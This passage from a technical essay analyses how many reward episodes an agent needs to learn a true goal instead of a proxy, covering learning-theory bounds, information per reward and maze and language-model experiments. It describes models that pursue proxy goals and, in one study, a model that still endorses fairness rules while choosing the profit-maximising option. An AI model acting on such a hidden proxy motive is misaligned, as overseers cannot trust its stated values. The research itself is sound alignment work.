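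With H = 100 and Δ = 0.2, each choice changes the chance of success by 0.002, and judging it takes on the order of 250,000 episodes. If a single choice accounted for the whole 0.2, judging it would take on the order of 25. The learner would still have to find out which of the 100 choices mattered, but the number of episodes needed for that grows slowly with the number of choices. In the earlier example of irrelevant habits, each further outcome halved the number of habits that still fitted the record, so going from 100 choices to 10,000 would take only about seven more outcomes.

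Step rewards would reduce the number of episodes needed in this task by more than a factor of H. If each step gave its own coin-flip reward, the learner could judge every choice separately with on the order of 1/Δ² episodes. The single factor of H comes from comparing the worst case for totals with the worst case for step rewards, which is a different task.

The exact match between the bounds has two limitations. First, Ren and Xie set aside logarithmic factors, including the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. In the hard case this logarithm is proportional to H, so the upper bound allows another factor of H. Second, the lower bound describes growth, but the errors it guarantees are very small. For H = 100, it applies only from 640,000 episodes upwards, and at that point it guarantees an error of at least 0.00012 on the 0–1 scale.

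### When the cost is exponential

If success requires every choice to be right, the number of episodes needed rises much faster. Ren and Xie consider the same chain of two-way choices, with data from a policy that chooses at random. The episode now earns 1 if all H choices are right and 0 otherwise. They prove that any learner with at most 2^(H−2) episodes can fall short by 1/8 or more on average. For H = 20, that is 262,144 episodes. If each right choice earned a reward, one episode would be enough, because a failed step would show that the other option was correct.

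The data contain each right choice half the time, so the coverage ratio at each step is 2. The theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie doesn't apply, because success here is the product of the step results, not their sum. We can turn it into a sum by recording in the state whether every choice so far was right, and giving a reward of 1 at the end if so. But random choices are all right in only one of every 2^H episodes on average, while the best policy's always are, so the coverage ratio C rises from 2 to 2^H.

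As Motwani and colleagues' formula already indicated, this problem does not arise for a mouse that reliably reaches whatever it heads for, because only its turn at the junction is unlikely.

The number of episodes needed to learn a task can grow exponentially even when each episode is short. Chen and colleagues construct a family of two-step tasks whose rewards depend on d unknown numbers. A learner that sees the reward for each step needs about d²/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. A learner that sees only the total, which lacks some of the information in the separate rewards, needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with d. They show that the task is then as hard as a known problem in which an action yields a reward only if it lies close to a hidden direction. In many dimensions, almost every guess yields nothing. This result is compatible with their upper bound because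 coverability can itself be exponentially large when there are so many different actions to try.

### How far back an outcome reaches

Length matters more directly if later steps weaken the effect of earlier ones. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) analyses two versions of a process that differ only at step t. Let D be the chi-squared divergence between the resulting states, a measure of how much they differ. Each later step preserves at most a fraction η of that difference, so after the remaining H−t steps, the difference in the final outcome is at most η^(H−t) · D. Telling the two versions apart from outcomes alone then takes on the order of 1/(η^(H−t) · D) episodes.

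Turning the formula round gives the critical horizon, which is how many steps back n outcomes can reach:

critical horizon ≈ ln(nD) / ln(1/η)

With D = 0.1, the formula gives these distances:

| Outcomes observed | η = 0.7 | η = 0.9 | η = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 steps | 22 steps | 229 steps |
| 10,000 | 19 steps | 66 steps | 687 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 32 steps | 109 steps | 1,146 steps |

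Each hundredfold increase in data adds the same number of steps, whereas a small change in η makes a large difference. A check partway through the process restarts the decay. With three evenly spaced checks in a 100-step process, information has to last only 25 steps at a time.

Repeated attempts from the same starting point tend to have similar outcomes, so they provide less information than the same number of independent attempts. If the correlation between outcomes is ρ, any number of attempts is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ones. In a test on grade-school mathematics, Emadi estimated ρ at about 0.49, so even a large group of attempts was equivalent to only about two independent ones.

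Suppose that after the junction the mouse is always heading for either the cheese or the corner, and at each step it switches destination with probability p. Then η = (1 − 2p)², which is 0.81 when p = 0.05. With that value of p, the original turn changes the chance of ending at the cheese by only 12 percentage points after 20 steps, and by 0.003 points after 100. If the mouse never switches, η = 1 and the turn's effect doesn't decay, however long the walk. The reward difference Δ therefore shrinks when the turn's effect decays, much as it does when the mouse often finds the cheese by accident.

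The exponential barrier also depends on the learner comparing only final outcomes. With p = 0.05 and 100 steps to go, it would need more than a billion episodes to detect the effect of the first turn by this method. If the learner also records which way the mouse is heading at each step, a hundred episodes give it 10,000 steps and about 500 changes of direction. These are plenty to show that the mouse usually keeps to its route, and so that turning towards the cheese is better. Wang and colleagues' method benefits from stored steps in a similar way.

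Emadi attributes the apparent conflict with Jia, Rakhlin and Xie to coverage worsening exponentially with length in deep processes. That can happen, but it doesn't in this example because the mouse often goes each way. A simpler explanation is that the two results concern different learning goals. The first turn is worth only 0.00003 of the return by the time the episode ends, so a learner that has to come within 0.01 of the best return can ignore that turn.

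### Late rewards and rare ones

Rewards can be sparse because they come only at the end of an episode or because few actions earn them. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separate these two cases in a model simple enough to solve exactly. An agent chooses a series of velocities, whose sum determines where it ends up. It gets a high reward only if it finishes close to a target, and it incurs a small penalty for effort along the way. It learns by a basic policy gradient, averaged over so many episodes that the updates contain no noise.

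In the simplest version, with a fixed target, the learning time depends very strongly on how far from the target the agent's typical endpoint is at the start. If d is that distance, measured in units of the target's effective width, then for large d

learning time ∝ e^(d²/2) / d²

Starting five widths away instead of four makes learning take about 50 times as long, because the agent almost never comes close enough to the target to learn anything. The time also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, but it doesn't grow with the number of steps, either in the formula or in 500 simulated runs. Since only the endpoint earns the main reward, the agent first learns to reach the target and later straightens its path. Straightening the path adds some time, but the error still shrinks exponentially during that phase.

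The junction behaves in much the same way when π, the probability of the right turn, is small. A mouse that starts at π = 0.25% instead of 5% needs about 17 times as many disambiguating episodes to reach 50%, even if the walk afterwards is a single step.

More exploration can remove much of the slowdown. If the agent varies its endpoint more when it is far from the target and less as it gets closer, the learning time grows with the cube of the distance. Starting five widths away instead of four then only about doubles the learning time.

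In the model, the average update towards the target needn't weaken as the number of steps grows. This finding is weaker than it looks, mainly because the averaging removes the noise that Hilton and colleagues found growing with the horizon. The model therefore can't show how many episodes an agent needs to estimate that average. Every episode also lasts the same total time, so adding steps only divides that time more finely, and the total amount of random exploration stays the same. Each step has its own parameters as well.

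### The results on one scale

The table puts the results on the 0–1 scale, leaving out constants and logarithms except where the logarithm is the point.

| Result | What the learner gets | Effect of length H | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Each reward when earned | At most (log H)³ | Few states, which behave the same at every step |
| Jia, Rakhlin and Xie | Total reward, fixed data | At most H³/ε² for the extra error | Data cover every relevant action in every state |
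| Chen and colleagues, upper bound | Total reward, own exploration | At most H³/ε² | Low coverability |
| Chen and colleagues, lower bound | Total reward, two steps | None; exponential in d | Reward with d unknown numbers |
| Ren and Xie, summed reward | Noisy total, fixed data | H²/ε², against H/ε² with step rewards | Many choices that each matter slightly |
| Ren and Xie, all steps must succeed | Success or failure, fixed data | 2^H | Random data rarely contain a success |
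| Emadi | Final outcomes only | (1/η)^(H−t) for step t | Later steps blur earlier differences |
| Vastola and Rajan | Reward mostly at the end, no noise | None on reaching the target | Fixed duration, separate parameters for each step |

The conversion for summed rewards divides by H, which turns a reward of up to 1 per step into one of up to 1/H. The converted upper bound therefore covers only tasks where no single step gives a reward above 1/H, which excludes a maze that gives all its reward at the cheese. The converted lower bound still holds for the wider class of tasks, because allowing larger single rewards can't make the hardest case easier.

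The mouse in the maze sees each step's reward as it happens. It earns its reward on the step that takes it to the cheese and zero on every other step. It still has to work out which earlier turn led to the cheese, but it doesn't have the problem these theorems about totals describe, which is dividing a total among hidden rewards. A better example of a hidden sum is a long report that gets a single overall grade for dozens of separate decisions.

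Length alone therefore doesn't determine how hard it is to learn from a disambiguating episode. The difficulty grows polynomially when many choices each contribute a little, and exponentially when success needs a long run of unlikely choices or when later events cancel the effects of early ones. A competent agent that faces a single decisive choice avoids all of these problems, provided it sometimes chooses correctly, but an agent whose choice of goal consists of many small decisions spread over a long task may not avoid them.

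### From average reward to the proxy goal

None of these theorems is stated in terms of a proxy. By the argument behind Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem, they rule out a proxy policy only if the error ε is smaller than αs, where α is the share of episodes that are disambiguating and s is the proxy policy's average shortfall in those episodes.

This makes the bounds much more demanding. If α = 0.01 and s = 0.5, ε must be below 0.005. For a bound that grows as 1/ε², the factor is 40,000, before any dependence on H. If the learner instead treats the disambiguating episodes as a separate task, an error below 0.5 is enough, and the factor is only 4. Only one episode in a hundred is disambiguating, so collecting them takes 100 times as many training episodes, which raises the factor to 400. This is still a hundred times smaller than 40,000 because the learner no longer has to detect a small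 change in an average dominated by ordinary episodes.

The mouse can in principle separate the two kinds of maze, since it sees where the cheese is. But a learner that uses only the disambiguating mazes misses everything it could learn from ordinary ones about getting around walls. A neural network separates the two kinds only partly, because it trains on both with the same parameters.

The coverage C depends on how rare the turn towards the cheese is in the data. If the data come from a mouse that makes this turn 5% of the time, the best policy makes it 20 times as often. Bounds proportional to C therefore grow by a factor of at least 20 in both calculations.

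How far the bounds apply to PPO or GRPO is also uncertain. The upper bounds are for algorithms that search every candidate policy or reward function, and Chen and colleagues call their main algorithm's search computationally inefficient. A policy gradient that gives every action the same credit could need far more episodes. The lower bounds of Ren and Xie hold for any method that learns from their fixed data, but PPO and GRPO collect new episodes as the policy improves, which can make successes more frequent.

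Meeting even the strictest of these bounds would show only that a learner does well on mazes like those in training. A network could learn the right route through every disambiguating maze it saw in training and still head for the corner in a new one. The Waterbirds network failed in a similar way on new minority images.

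## How much information a reward carries compared with a label

The theorems about episode length give the number of episodes that particular tasks and methods need. Information theory sets a simpler limit, because a learner can't get more information from a reward than the reward contains. This information is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

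### About one bit per episode

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and others at that AI company, applies this limit to policy gradients. It treats the reward function as unknown and works out how much one update can reveal about it. The update, G, is the advantage times S, the sum of the directions ∇ log π for all the actions. S depends only on the policy and the actions it happened to take, so it reveals nothing about what earns a reward. Only the advantage does that. If R is the reward function, then

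I(G; R | history) ≤ H(advantage)

I is the information the update gives about R, and H is the entropy, the average information in an outcome. If the advantage can take only two values, H is at most one bit, however long the episode is. But a language model trained on worked answers gets a correct token at every position, so the information it receives can grow with the answer's length.

One of the article's experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, that is 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained on 5.3 million episodes. At the same rate, it received at most 5.3 million bits, about two-thirds of a megabyte.

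In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord compares rewards and labels by the information they carry per token. A reasoning episode can run to more than 10,000 tokens, and a long agent task to perhaps a million, yet the reward gives the model less than one bit for all that text. Ord estimates that predicting the next token supplies about 3 bits per token for most of a model's initial training. The gap affects how much computation training takes, but it doesn't make a long episode less informative than a short one. Ord also warns that these figures are upper limits, that graded rewards could carry more, and that much of the text on the internet doesn't help much with any given task.

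A pass/fail reward reaches the one-bit ceiling only if the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability p, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The averages in the first three rows below, for 4, 2 and 1 successes in 8 attempts, come from *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026). The other figures follow from the same formula.

| Success rate | Average bits per outcome | Bits in a success | Bits in a failure |
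|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 2.0 | 0.42 |
| 12.5% | 0.54 | 3.0 | 0.19 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 4.3 | 0.07 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 | 0.014 |

At a 1% success rate, the 320,000 attempts would carry about 26,000 bits in total.

Rewards from repeated attempts at one problem also carry overlapping information. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) makes this argument for problems with a single correct final answer. K attempts can propose at most K different answers, and at most one of them is right, so the K rewards carry at most log₂(K + 1) bits about the answer. For 32 attempts that is about 5 bits, which lowers the ceiling for 10,000 problems from 320,000 bits to about 50,000.

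Thinking Machines note that the limit may apply only to policy gradients, because a method that also learns to predict its observations could get much more from each episode. A mouse that learned this way would learn the layout of the walls as it walked. That would help it reach the cheese, but not work out whether the reward is for the cheese or for the corner.

### The ceiling on a two-class label

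A label that says "waterbird" or "landbird" can't carry more than one bit on average either. In Waterbirds, 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so a label carries 0.78 bits on average. That drops to 0.24 bits for a network that has learned how often each bird appears on each background, because the label usually matches the background.

For such a network, the 240 minority images supply 72% of the remaining information, though they are 5% of the data. The label on a waterbird over land carries 6.0 bits, and the label on a landbird over water carries 2.8. Rare rewards are informative in the same way, since a success that happens 5% of the time carries 4.3 bits.

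However, a minority image always comes with its surprising label, whereas the mouse has to produce the surprising success itself. *sft v rl* proves, under some symmetry assumptions, that a correct example carries log₂(1/α) bits if the model would have produced a correct one with probability α (α here is not the disambiguating share). When α is 1%, an example carries 6.6 bits, while a reward carries 0.08 bits per attempt. The advantage disappears if the trainers have to find the example by sampling from the model, since that takes about 100 attempts.

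These figures measure how unexpected an outcome is under the current model, not how much it reveals about the goal. Suppose a mouse knows that exactly one of two equally likely branches at a junction leads to a reward. If it takes one branch and finds nothing, it learns that the other is right, just as it would from a label. That is one full bit about the goal, even if the mouse takes the unrewarded branch 95% of the time. With three equally likely branches, a label would give 1.6 bits and a failure only 0.6, because the failure rules out just one branch.

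At a two-way junction it can identify, an ideal learner gets the same information from a disambiguating episode as from a minority example, so the one-bit ceiling doesn't by itself make the episode weaker.

### Finding the action that mattered

A real episode doesn't identify the junction. In the earlier episode, only one of the 100 two-way choices decides the outcome. Suppose the learner knows that the first option is right at that choice, but doesn't know which choice it is. Finding it among 100 equally likely candidates takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, so even an ideal learner needs at least 7 pass/fail outcomes.

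Seven episodes are enough if the learner can plan them. It numbers the choices from 0 to 99 and writes each number as seven binary digits. In the first episode, it takes the first option wherever the first digit is 1 and the second option everywhere else. A success means the decisive choice's number starts with 1. Six more episodes reveal the other six digits. If the learner also has to find out which option is right, there are 200 possibilities, so it needs at least 8 outcomes.

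A label on the decisive action avoids this search because the labeler has already supplied the 6.6 bits by choosing where to put it. A policy gradient doesn't keep a list of candidates, and in the earlier example it had to average over about 99 episodes when all the choices shared one parameter.

Seven outcomes are enough only if each one rules out about half of the remaining candidates. A mouse with strong habits may depart from them at only one step in an episode, and the outcome then tests only that step. Yueksel (2026) proves in *Verification with Transfer* that a learner limited to this kind of search, submitting complete answers and finding out only whether each is correct, needs 2ᵏ − 1 checks to be certain of a k-bit answer, or 127 checks for 7 bits. Each well-chosen bit of information from elsewhere halves the number of candidates, so two bits would reduce the 127 checks to 31.

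A network trained on an image labeled "waterbird" still has to learn whether the label depends on the bird, the background or something else. If 100 features of the image are equally plausible, finding the right one also takes 6.6 bits. An agent learning from rewards has to find both the decisive action and the feature that should have guided it. With 100 candidates for each, finding the right one of 10,000 equally plausible combinations takes 13.3 bits.

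By this count, an ideal learner needs at least 14 outcomes instead of 7 labels, so the 100 actions only double the minimum. This assumes that every outcome carries a full bit. At a 1% success rate, 13.3 bits would take at least 165 outcomes on average. A real network could need far more because it doesn't search through the candidates systematically.

### Why a small update can be enough

If rewards carry so little information, it is puzzling that they improve language models so much. One explanation is that the model already has most of the ability it needs, and training only has to make it use that ability more often, which could require little new information.

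Several experiments support this by limiting how much training can change a model. Thinking Machines used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the smallest addition has about 3 million adjustable numbers. Trained with policy gradients, a model with this addition learned mathematics as well as one in which every weight could change. Three million numbers can easily hold 320,000 bits, so the result fits the information argument, but it doesn't show how few bits would have been enough.

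Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reduced the update much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, by adjusting only 13 numbers. At 16 bits each, the update takes up 208 bits. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% when they trained with rewards, but only to 83% when they trained on worked solutions.

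The starting score may slightly overstate this result. A separate table in the paper, which takes its baselines from earlier work, lists the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, so part of the gain may come from adapting to the prompt or the answer format. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 adjustable numbers and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% when the whole model could change.

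Training can use many more rewards than the final update has bits. The GSM8K run used 90,000 rewards (7,500 problems, 4 attempts at each and 3 passes through the data) to find a 208-bit update, or more than 400 rewards per bit. Some of those rewards were probably unnecessary, but the comparison shows how far a policy gradient can be from an ideal learner.

Morris and colleagues hypothesize that worked solutions did worse because a solution doesn't mark which of its words matter, so the model has to use some of its 13 numbers to imitate incidental wording. With rewards, they suggest, the useful differences between attempts go together with success while the irrelevant ones tend to cancel out, so the bits a reward provides, though fewer, all concern whether the model succeeded.

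The resulting changes in behaviour can also be small. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared four models before and after training with rewards. Training changed a model's preferred next token at only about 1–4% of positions, and the new choice was nearly always among the original model's five most likely tokens. The changes were concentrated where the original model was uncertain.

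They then let the original model write answers, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed. This was bound to reproduce the trained model's accuracy exactly, and it did, because both models always chose their most likely token and so the substitutions recreated the trained model's answers. In a better test, they substituted the trained model's choice only where the original model was very uncertain. This affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens, matched the trained model's accuracy in one of the four comparisons and recovered much of the gain in the others.

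*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) also found that adding a small trained vector at each layer could match full training on standard mathematics benchmarks. All these experiments started with language models already trained on enormous amounts of text. A mouse that starts with random weights has to learn from its rewards how to recognise walls and get around them, as well as what to look for. Morris and colleagues found that smaller language models needed larger updates, and they caution that their results may not extend beyond mathematics.

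### Switching between goals the model already represents

A pretrained model may already represent both the true goal and the proxy, in which case it only has to learn which one to follow. If it assigns each a probability of one half, one bit is enough to decide between them.

Earlier training rarely leaves the two goals equally likely, though. Suppose it favours the proxy by 1,000 to 1. Ambiguous episodes don't change those odds, because both goals predict the same rewards. If a disambiguating outcome is twice as likely under the true goal, it supplies one bit of evidence and halves the odds. After about ten such outcomes, the two goals are equally likely. If earlier training had instead favoured the true goal by 1,000 to 1, the model would need no disambiguating episodes, and it would take about ten misleading outcomes to make the goals equally likely. A neural network's starting point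 can matter in a similar way, even though the network doesn't calculate odds like this.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that when several policies solve a new task, training with rewards tends to find one that stays close to the original model's behaviour. They measure closeness on the new task, so in ordinary mazes closeness can't separate two goals that produce identical behaviour. In the rare disambiguating mazes, the tendency to stay close would favour whichever way the model already tended to go, as long as the loss of reward there was too small to correct it.

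Small agents trained from scratch also carry goals over from earlier training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach an object of one shape and colour, and then trained many of them to reach a different object. Agents kept valuing features of the first object even when the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more strongly and the second object's new feature much less. In mazes where the cheese is in the corner, an agent that already values either cheese or corners might therefore learn little about the other.

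*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions in language models. The models assigned trading crews to jobs in an invented world, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by picking the cheapest crew. Some models first trained on documents about dispatchers who followed the charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximised profit. All of them then learned from 8,192 example assignments in which both motives led to the same choice.

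When the motives later conflicted, the models mostly followed the one from the documents. The largest model chose the charter's crew 90% of the time after the charter documents, and the cheapest crew 92% of the time after the profit documents. The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured the opposite motive. The model's choice of the charter's crew after the charter documents fell to 13%, and its choice of the cheapest crew after the profit documents fell to 46%.

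The paper calls this a reversal in both directions, but in the second case the model still chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's, 46% to 38%. A 27-billion-parameter model did reverse, from choosing the cheapest crew 84% of the time to choosing the charter's crew 78% of the time. Most conditions used a single training run.

These examples show that a small share of conflicting data can change which motive a model follows, whichever one its earlier training favoured. They were labels, though, so they don't show that 164 disambiguating episodes would have the same effect. An ideal learner that considered only these two motives would have needed just one example. The change in motive was also hard to detect in conversation, because after the switch to profit the charter-trained model could still recall the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

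Training with rewards had a different effect. The researchers trained other models with GRPO on ambiguous assignments, without letting them reason before they answered. All the models came to favour the cheapest crew by a small majority, and the charter documents made a difference of only about 8 percentage points. The rewards contained no information about which motive was correct, so something else must have caused this preference. Comparing prices may be easier to learn than applying several rules in order. When models could reason first, the charter-trained one often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

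## Experiments that vary the share of disambiguating episodes

Baines and colleagues trained language models on labelled examples, and most of the models changed the motive they followed when 2% of the examples favoured the opposite motive. The closest experiments with rewards use small games, in which researchers varied how many training levels distinguish the true goal from a proxy.

### Moving the coin and the cheese

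Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents and varied how often the coin appeared at a random place in training levels instead of at the end. In test levels, where the coin was always placed randomly, agents trained with random coins in just 2% of levels missed it far less often than agents trained with none. Higher percentages reduced the misses further. The agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, so 2% was about 2,000 levels, and an agent could play each one many times. The researchers didn't test percentages between zero and 2%, so a smaller one might also have worked.

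An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it sometimes, so the number of coins collected overstates how well an agent has learned the true goal. To correct for this, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would hit a coin it couldn't see. If that rate were 40%, an agent that collected 50% of the coins would be only a sixth of the way from ignoring the coin to always getting it.

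Even the agents that had never trained with a randomly placed coin missed fewer coins than this baseline predicts. They apparently had a slight tendency to go for the coin, although it was too weak to show in most levels. Such a tendency can matter a lot for learning, because the average update from a disambiguating episode is proportional to π, the probability that the agent already takes the true-goal branch.

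In their maze, the same researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner and widened the region from size 1 to size 16. Wider regions led to better results when the cheese could be anywhere. But the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which they found somewhat surprising.

This is very surprising if we only count disambiguating episodes. In a three-by-three region, randomly placed cheese misses the exact corner eight times out of nine, so almost 90% of the levels would be disambiguating. But the reward difference is small in all of them, because a mouse that goes to the corner first needs only a few more steps to reach the cheese. These levels also do not discourage the slightly different proxy of going to the corner area and then taking any cheese nearby.

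### Three mazes and a wide range of shares

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α from 0.001% to 10% and trained agents at 0% and 100% for comparison. They used three tasks, all in mazes of 13 by 13 cells with a limit of 128 steps.

| Task | Reward | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | 1 for reaching the cheese | Go to the top-left corner | Cheese in a random place | About 10% |
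| Cheese on a Dish | 1 for reaching the cheese | Go to the dish | Cheese and dish in separate places | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 1 for each chest opened | Collect keys for their own sake | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

Ordinary training here means domain randomization, which draws a fresh batch of levels for every update and keeps α fixed. The agents learned by PPO with a critic, using a discount factor of 0.999 and λ = 0.95. The researchers tested each trained agent on 256 distinguishing levels and averaged the results over several training runs (eight in Cheese in the Corner).

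Performance on distinguishing levels fell when their share was below the values in the table. To check that the agents had learned a proxy and weren't just bad at mazes, the researchers scored them on ordinary levels and measured how often they reached the proxy goal on distinguishing levels. The agents did well on ordinary levels, and those that missed the cheese on distinguishing levels were reaching the corner or the dish instead. In Keys and Chests, where a proxy reward is harder to define, the researchers counted the keys the mouse carried and found the same pattern.

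The change from one goal to the other was gradual. For one agent from each Cheese in the Corner setting, the researchers kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. Agents trained with a larger α reached the cheese in more of these positions, but some still failed in a few areas of the maze. An agent can learn to go for the cheese in part of the maze and for the corner elsewhere, which a single threshold doesn't show.

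Theorem 1 allows a proxy policy to survive below some value of α, but it doesn't predict a tenfold difference between tasks with the same grid, time limit and training method.

### From shares to numbers

Each update used 256 levels and 128 steps in each, so a run of 200 million steps included about 1.56 million levels. That gives the following numbers of distinguishing levels:

| α | Per update | In 200 million steps |
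|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 156,000 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 15,600 |
| 0.1% | 0.26 | 1,560 |
| 0.01% | 0.026 | 156 |
| 0.001% | 0.0026 | 16 |

Ordinary training therefore needed roughly 156,000 distinguishing levels in Cheese in the Corner and 15,600 in Cheese on a Dish. Keys and Chests ran for 400 million steps, so its 10% share comes to about 312,000 distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, about 7% of the distinguishing levels could not produce a reward difference because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. Walls also blocked the cheese in about 18% of the ordinary levels, since a corner is easier to block, so at α = 10% the distinguishing levels made up about 11% of the solvable levels.

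These are numbers of levels, and a mouse may play a level more than once. If a level restarts whenever an episode ends, as it did in the researchers' tests, the number of episodes depends on what the mouse does. In Cheese in the Corner, reaching an empty corner doesn't end the episode, so a mouse that stays there plays the level only once in its 128 steps. In Cheese on a Dish, touching the dish ends the episode even if the cheese is elsewhere. Two random cells in the grid are roughly ten moves apart, so a mouse that always heads for the dish could fail about 12 times in 128 steps.

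On these assumptions, the 15,600 levels in Cheese on a Dish could contain up to about 190,000 failures, compared with about 145,000 in the solvable levels of Cheese in the Corner. The totals are this close partly by luck, because the thresholds are only approximate and a mouse that has begun to learn no longer fails every time. Still, the calculation shows that the tenfold difference between the tasks in the share of levels needn't mean a tenfold difference in the number of missed rewards.

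### Does the share matter, or only the total?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether longer training could make up for a smaller share of disambiguating episodes, as it would if only their total number mattered. In Cheese on a Dish, they extended ordinary runs from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion, with three runs per setting. At α = 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish. At smaller shares, the extra training helped progressively less, and even 1.5 billion steps didn't match what most of the researchers' alternative methods achieved in 200 million.

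The result at 0.1% fits the idea that learning depends on the total number of distinguishing levels seen. Over 1.5 billion steps, those agents saw about 11,700 of them, close to the 15,600 that were enough at 1%. The failures at smaller shares fit this idea too. At 0.01%, the longest run contained about 1,170 distinguishing levels, fewer than the 1,560 that had been too few at 0.1%. Giving those agents 15,600 would have taken about 20 billion steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would eventually have learned the true goal.

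The share could also matter in its own right, because ambiguous episodes can strengthen the proxy. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse an agent that chooses among several fixed policies with adjustable probabilities. If policy i has probability wᵢ and average reward rᵢ, and the agent's overall average reward is J, training changes the score that determines wᵢ at the rate

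wᵢ(rᵢ − J)

Two policies that earn the same reward have the same rᵢ − J, but the more probable one gets the larger increase. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when two policies both earn the highest reward, the one that starts out more probable keeps increasing its lead.

Suppose that early in training a mouse wanders aimlessly in 60% of episodes, goes to the corner in 30% and goes to the cheese in 10%. In an ordinary maze, wandering earns nothing, and going to the corner or the cheese earns a reward of 1. By the time training on ordinary mazes has reduced wandering to 1%, the formula gives 95% for the corner and 4% for the cheese. The ratio of corner episodes to cheese episodes has risen from 3 to 1 to about 24 to 1, even though both policies earned the same reward throughout.

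A disambiguating episode that arrives after this drift acts on a much smaller π. Episodes that are common from the start can counteract the drift early, but the same number may achieve less if they are rare, because most of the drift happens first. The drift slows as the mouse stops failing, because J then approaches the highest possible reward. The same proof also shows that a policy with even slightly less than the highest average reward eventually loses all its probability, so in this model any α above zero is eventually enough, provided that following the proxy reduces reward. A network whose policies share parameters may behave differently.

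### What else differs between the mazes

Timing may be one reason Cheese on a Dish needed a smaller share of disambiguating episodes. The episode ends when the mouse touches the dish, and any reward the critic still expected counts as a shortfall on that step. With the settings the researchers used, a wrong turn ten moves earlier receives about 59% of that shortfall. In Cheese in the Corner, the shortfall may come only when time runs out. If that is 100 moves after the wrong turn, the turn receives about 0.5% of it.

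But the two tasks differ in other ways that favour Cheese on a Dish. A mouse that has reached an empty corner can still wander into the cheese, which shrinks the reward difference, whereas a mouse that has touched the dish can't. In ordinary levels, the mouse in Cheese on a Dish also practises reaching cheese all over the maze, while the mouse in Cheese in the Corner only has to reach one cell. When the cheese moves, the mouse trained on the corner may have to learn both what to look for and how to get there.

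In Keys and Chests, the reward difference depends heavily on the time limit. A mouse that opened the three chests of a distinguishing level on steps 20, 40 and 60 would get a return of 2.89. If it first spent 40 steps collecting unnecessary keys, its return would be 2.77, only about 4% lower. If the detour left no time for the last chest, it would lose about a third of its return. Episodes in this task can contain several rewards, yet the task needed about the same share of distinguishing levels as Cheese in the Corner, which has only one reward. More frequent rewards don't necessarily lower the threshold if they barely distinguish the goals.

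One experiment changed the threshold without changing the rewards or their timing. In Cheese on a Dish, the network receives the maze as a stack of grids, each showing where one kind of object is. The main experiments used one grid for the cheese and six identical grids for the dish, to encourage the network to learn the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then varied the number of dish grids. With one dish grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small values of α. With more, training was much more likely to produce an agent that pursued the dish.

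A simple model shows why. In it, the network scores each cell by adding up the weights of the grids that mark it, and all the weights start near zero. In an ordinary level, the cheese and the dish are in the same cell, so a reward raises all seven weights equally. When the two are apart, six grids mark the dish's cell and one marks the cheese's, so the dish's cell scores six times as high and the mouse seldom tries the cheese. If the cheese and the dish had one grid each, their cells would score the same and the mouse would try the cheese half the time.

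Brown and Young found a related effect in their maze agents, whose preferences in new mazes depended more on an object's shape than on its colour. The threshold can therefore depend on how easily a network learns each feature, regardless of when the reward arrives. The same difficulty arises with minority-group examples in supervised learning, so a high threshold isn't by itself evidence that sparse rewards are the cause.

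### Replaying the levels where the agent falls short

If disambiguating levels are too rare, training can use the ones it has more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran their experiments mainly to test methods that do this by selecting levels with high regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the agent's current return. A mouse that always runs to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there, and a regret close to 1 when the cheese is somewhere else. Selecting for high regret should therefore pick out the disambiguating levels without anyone having to know what the proxy is.

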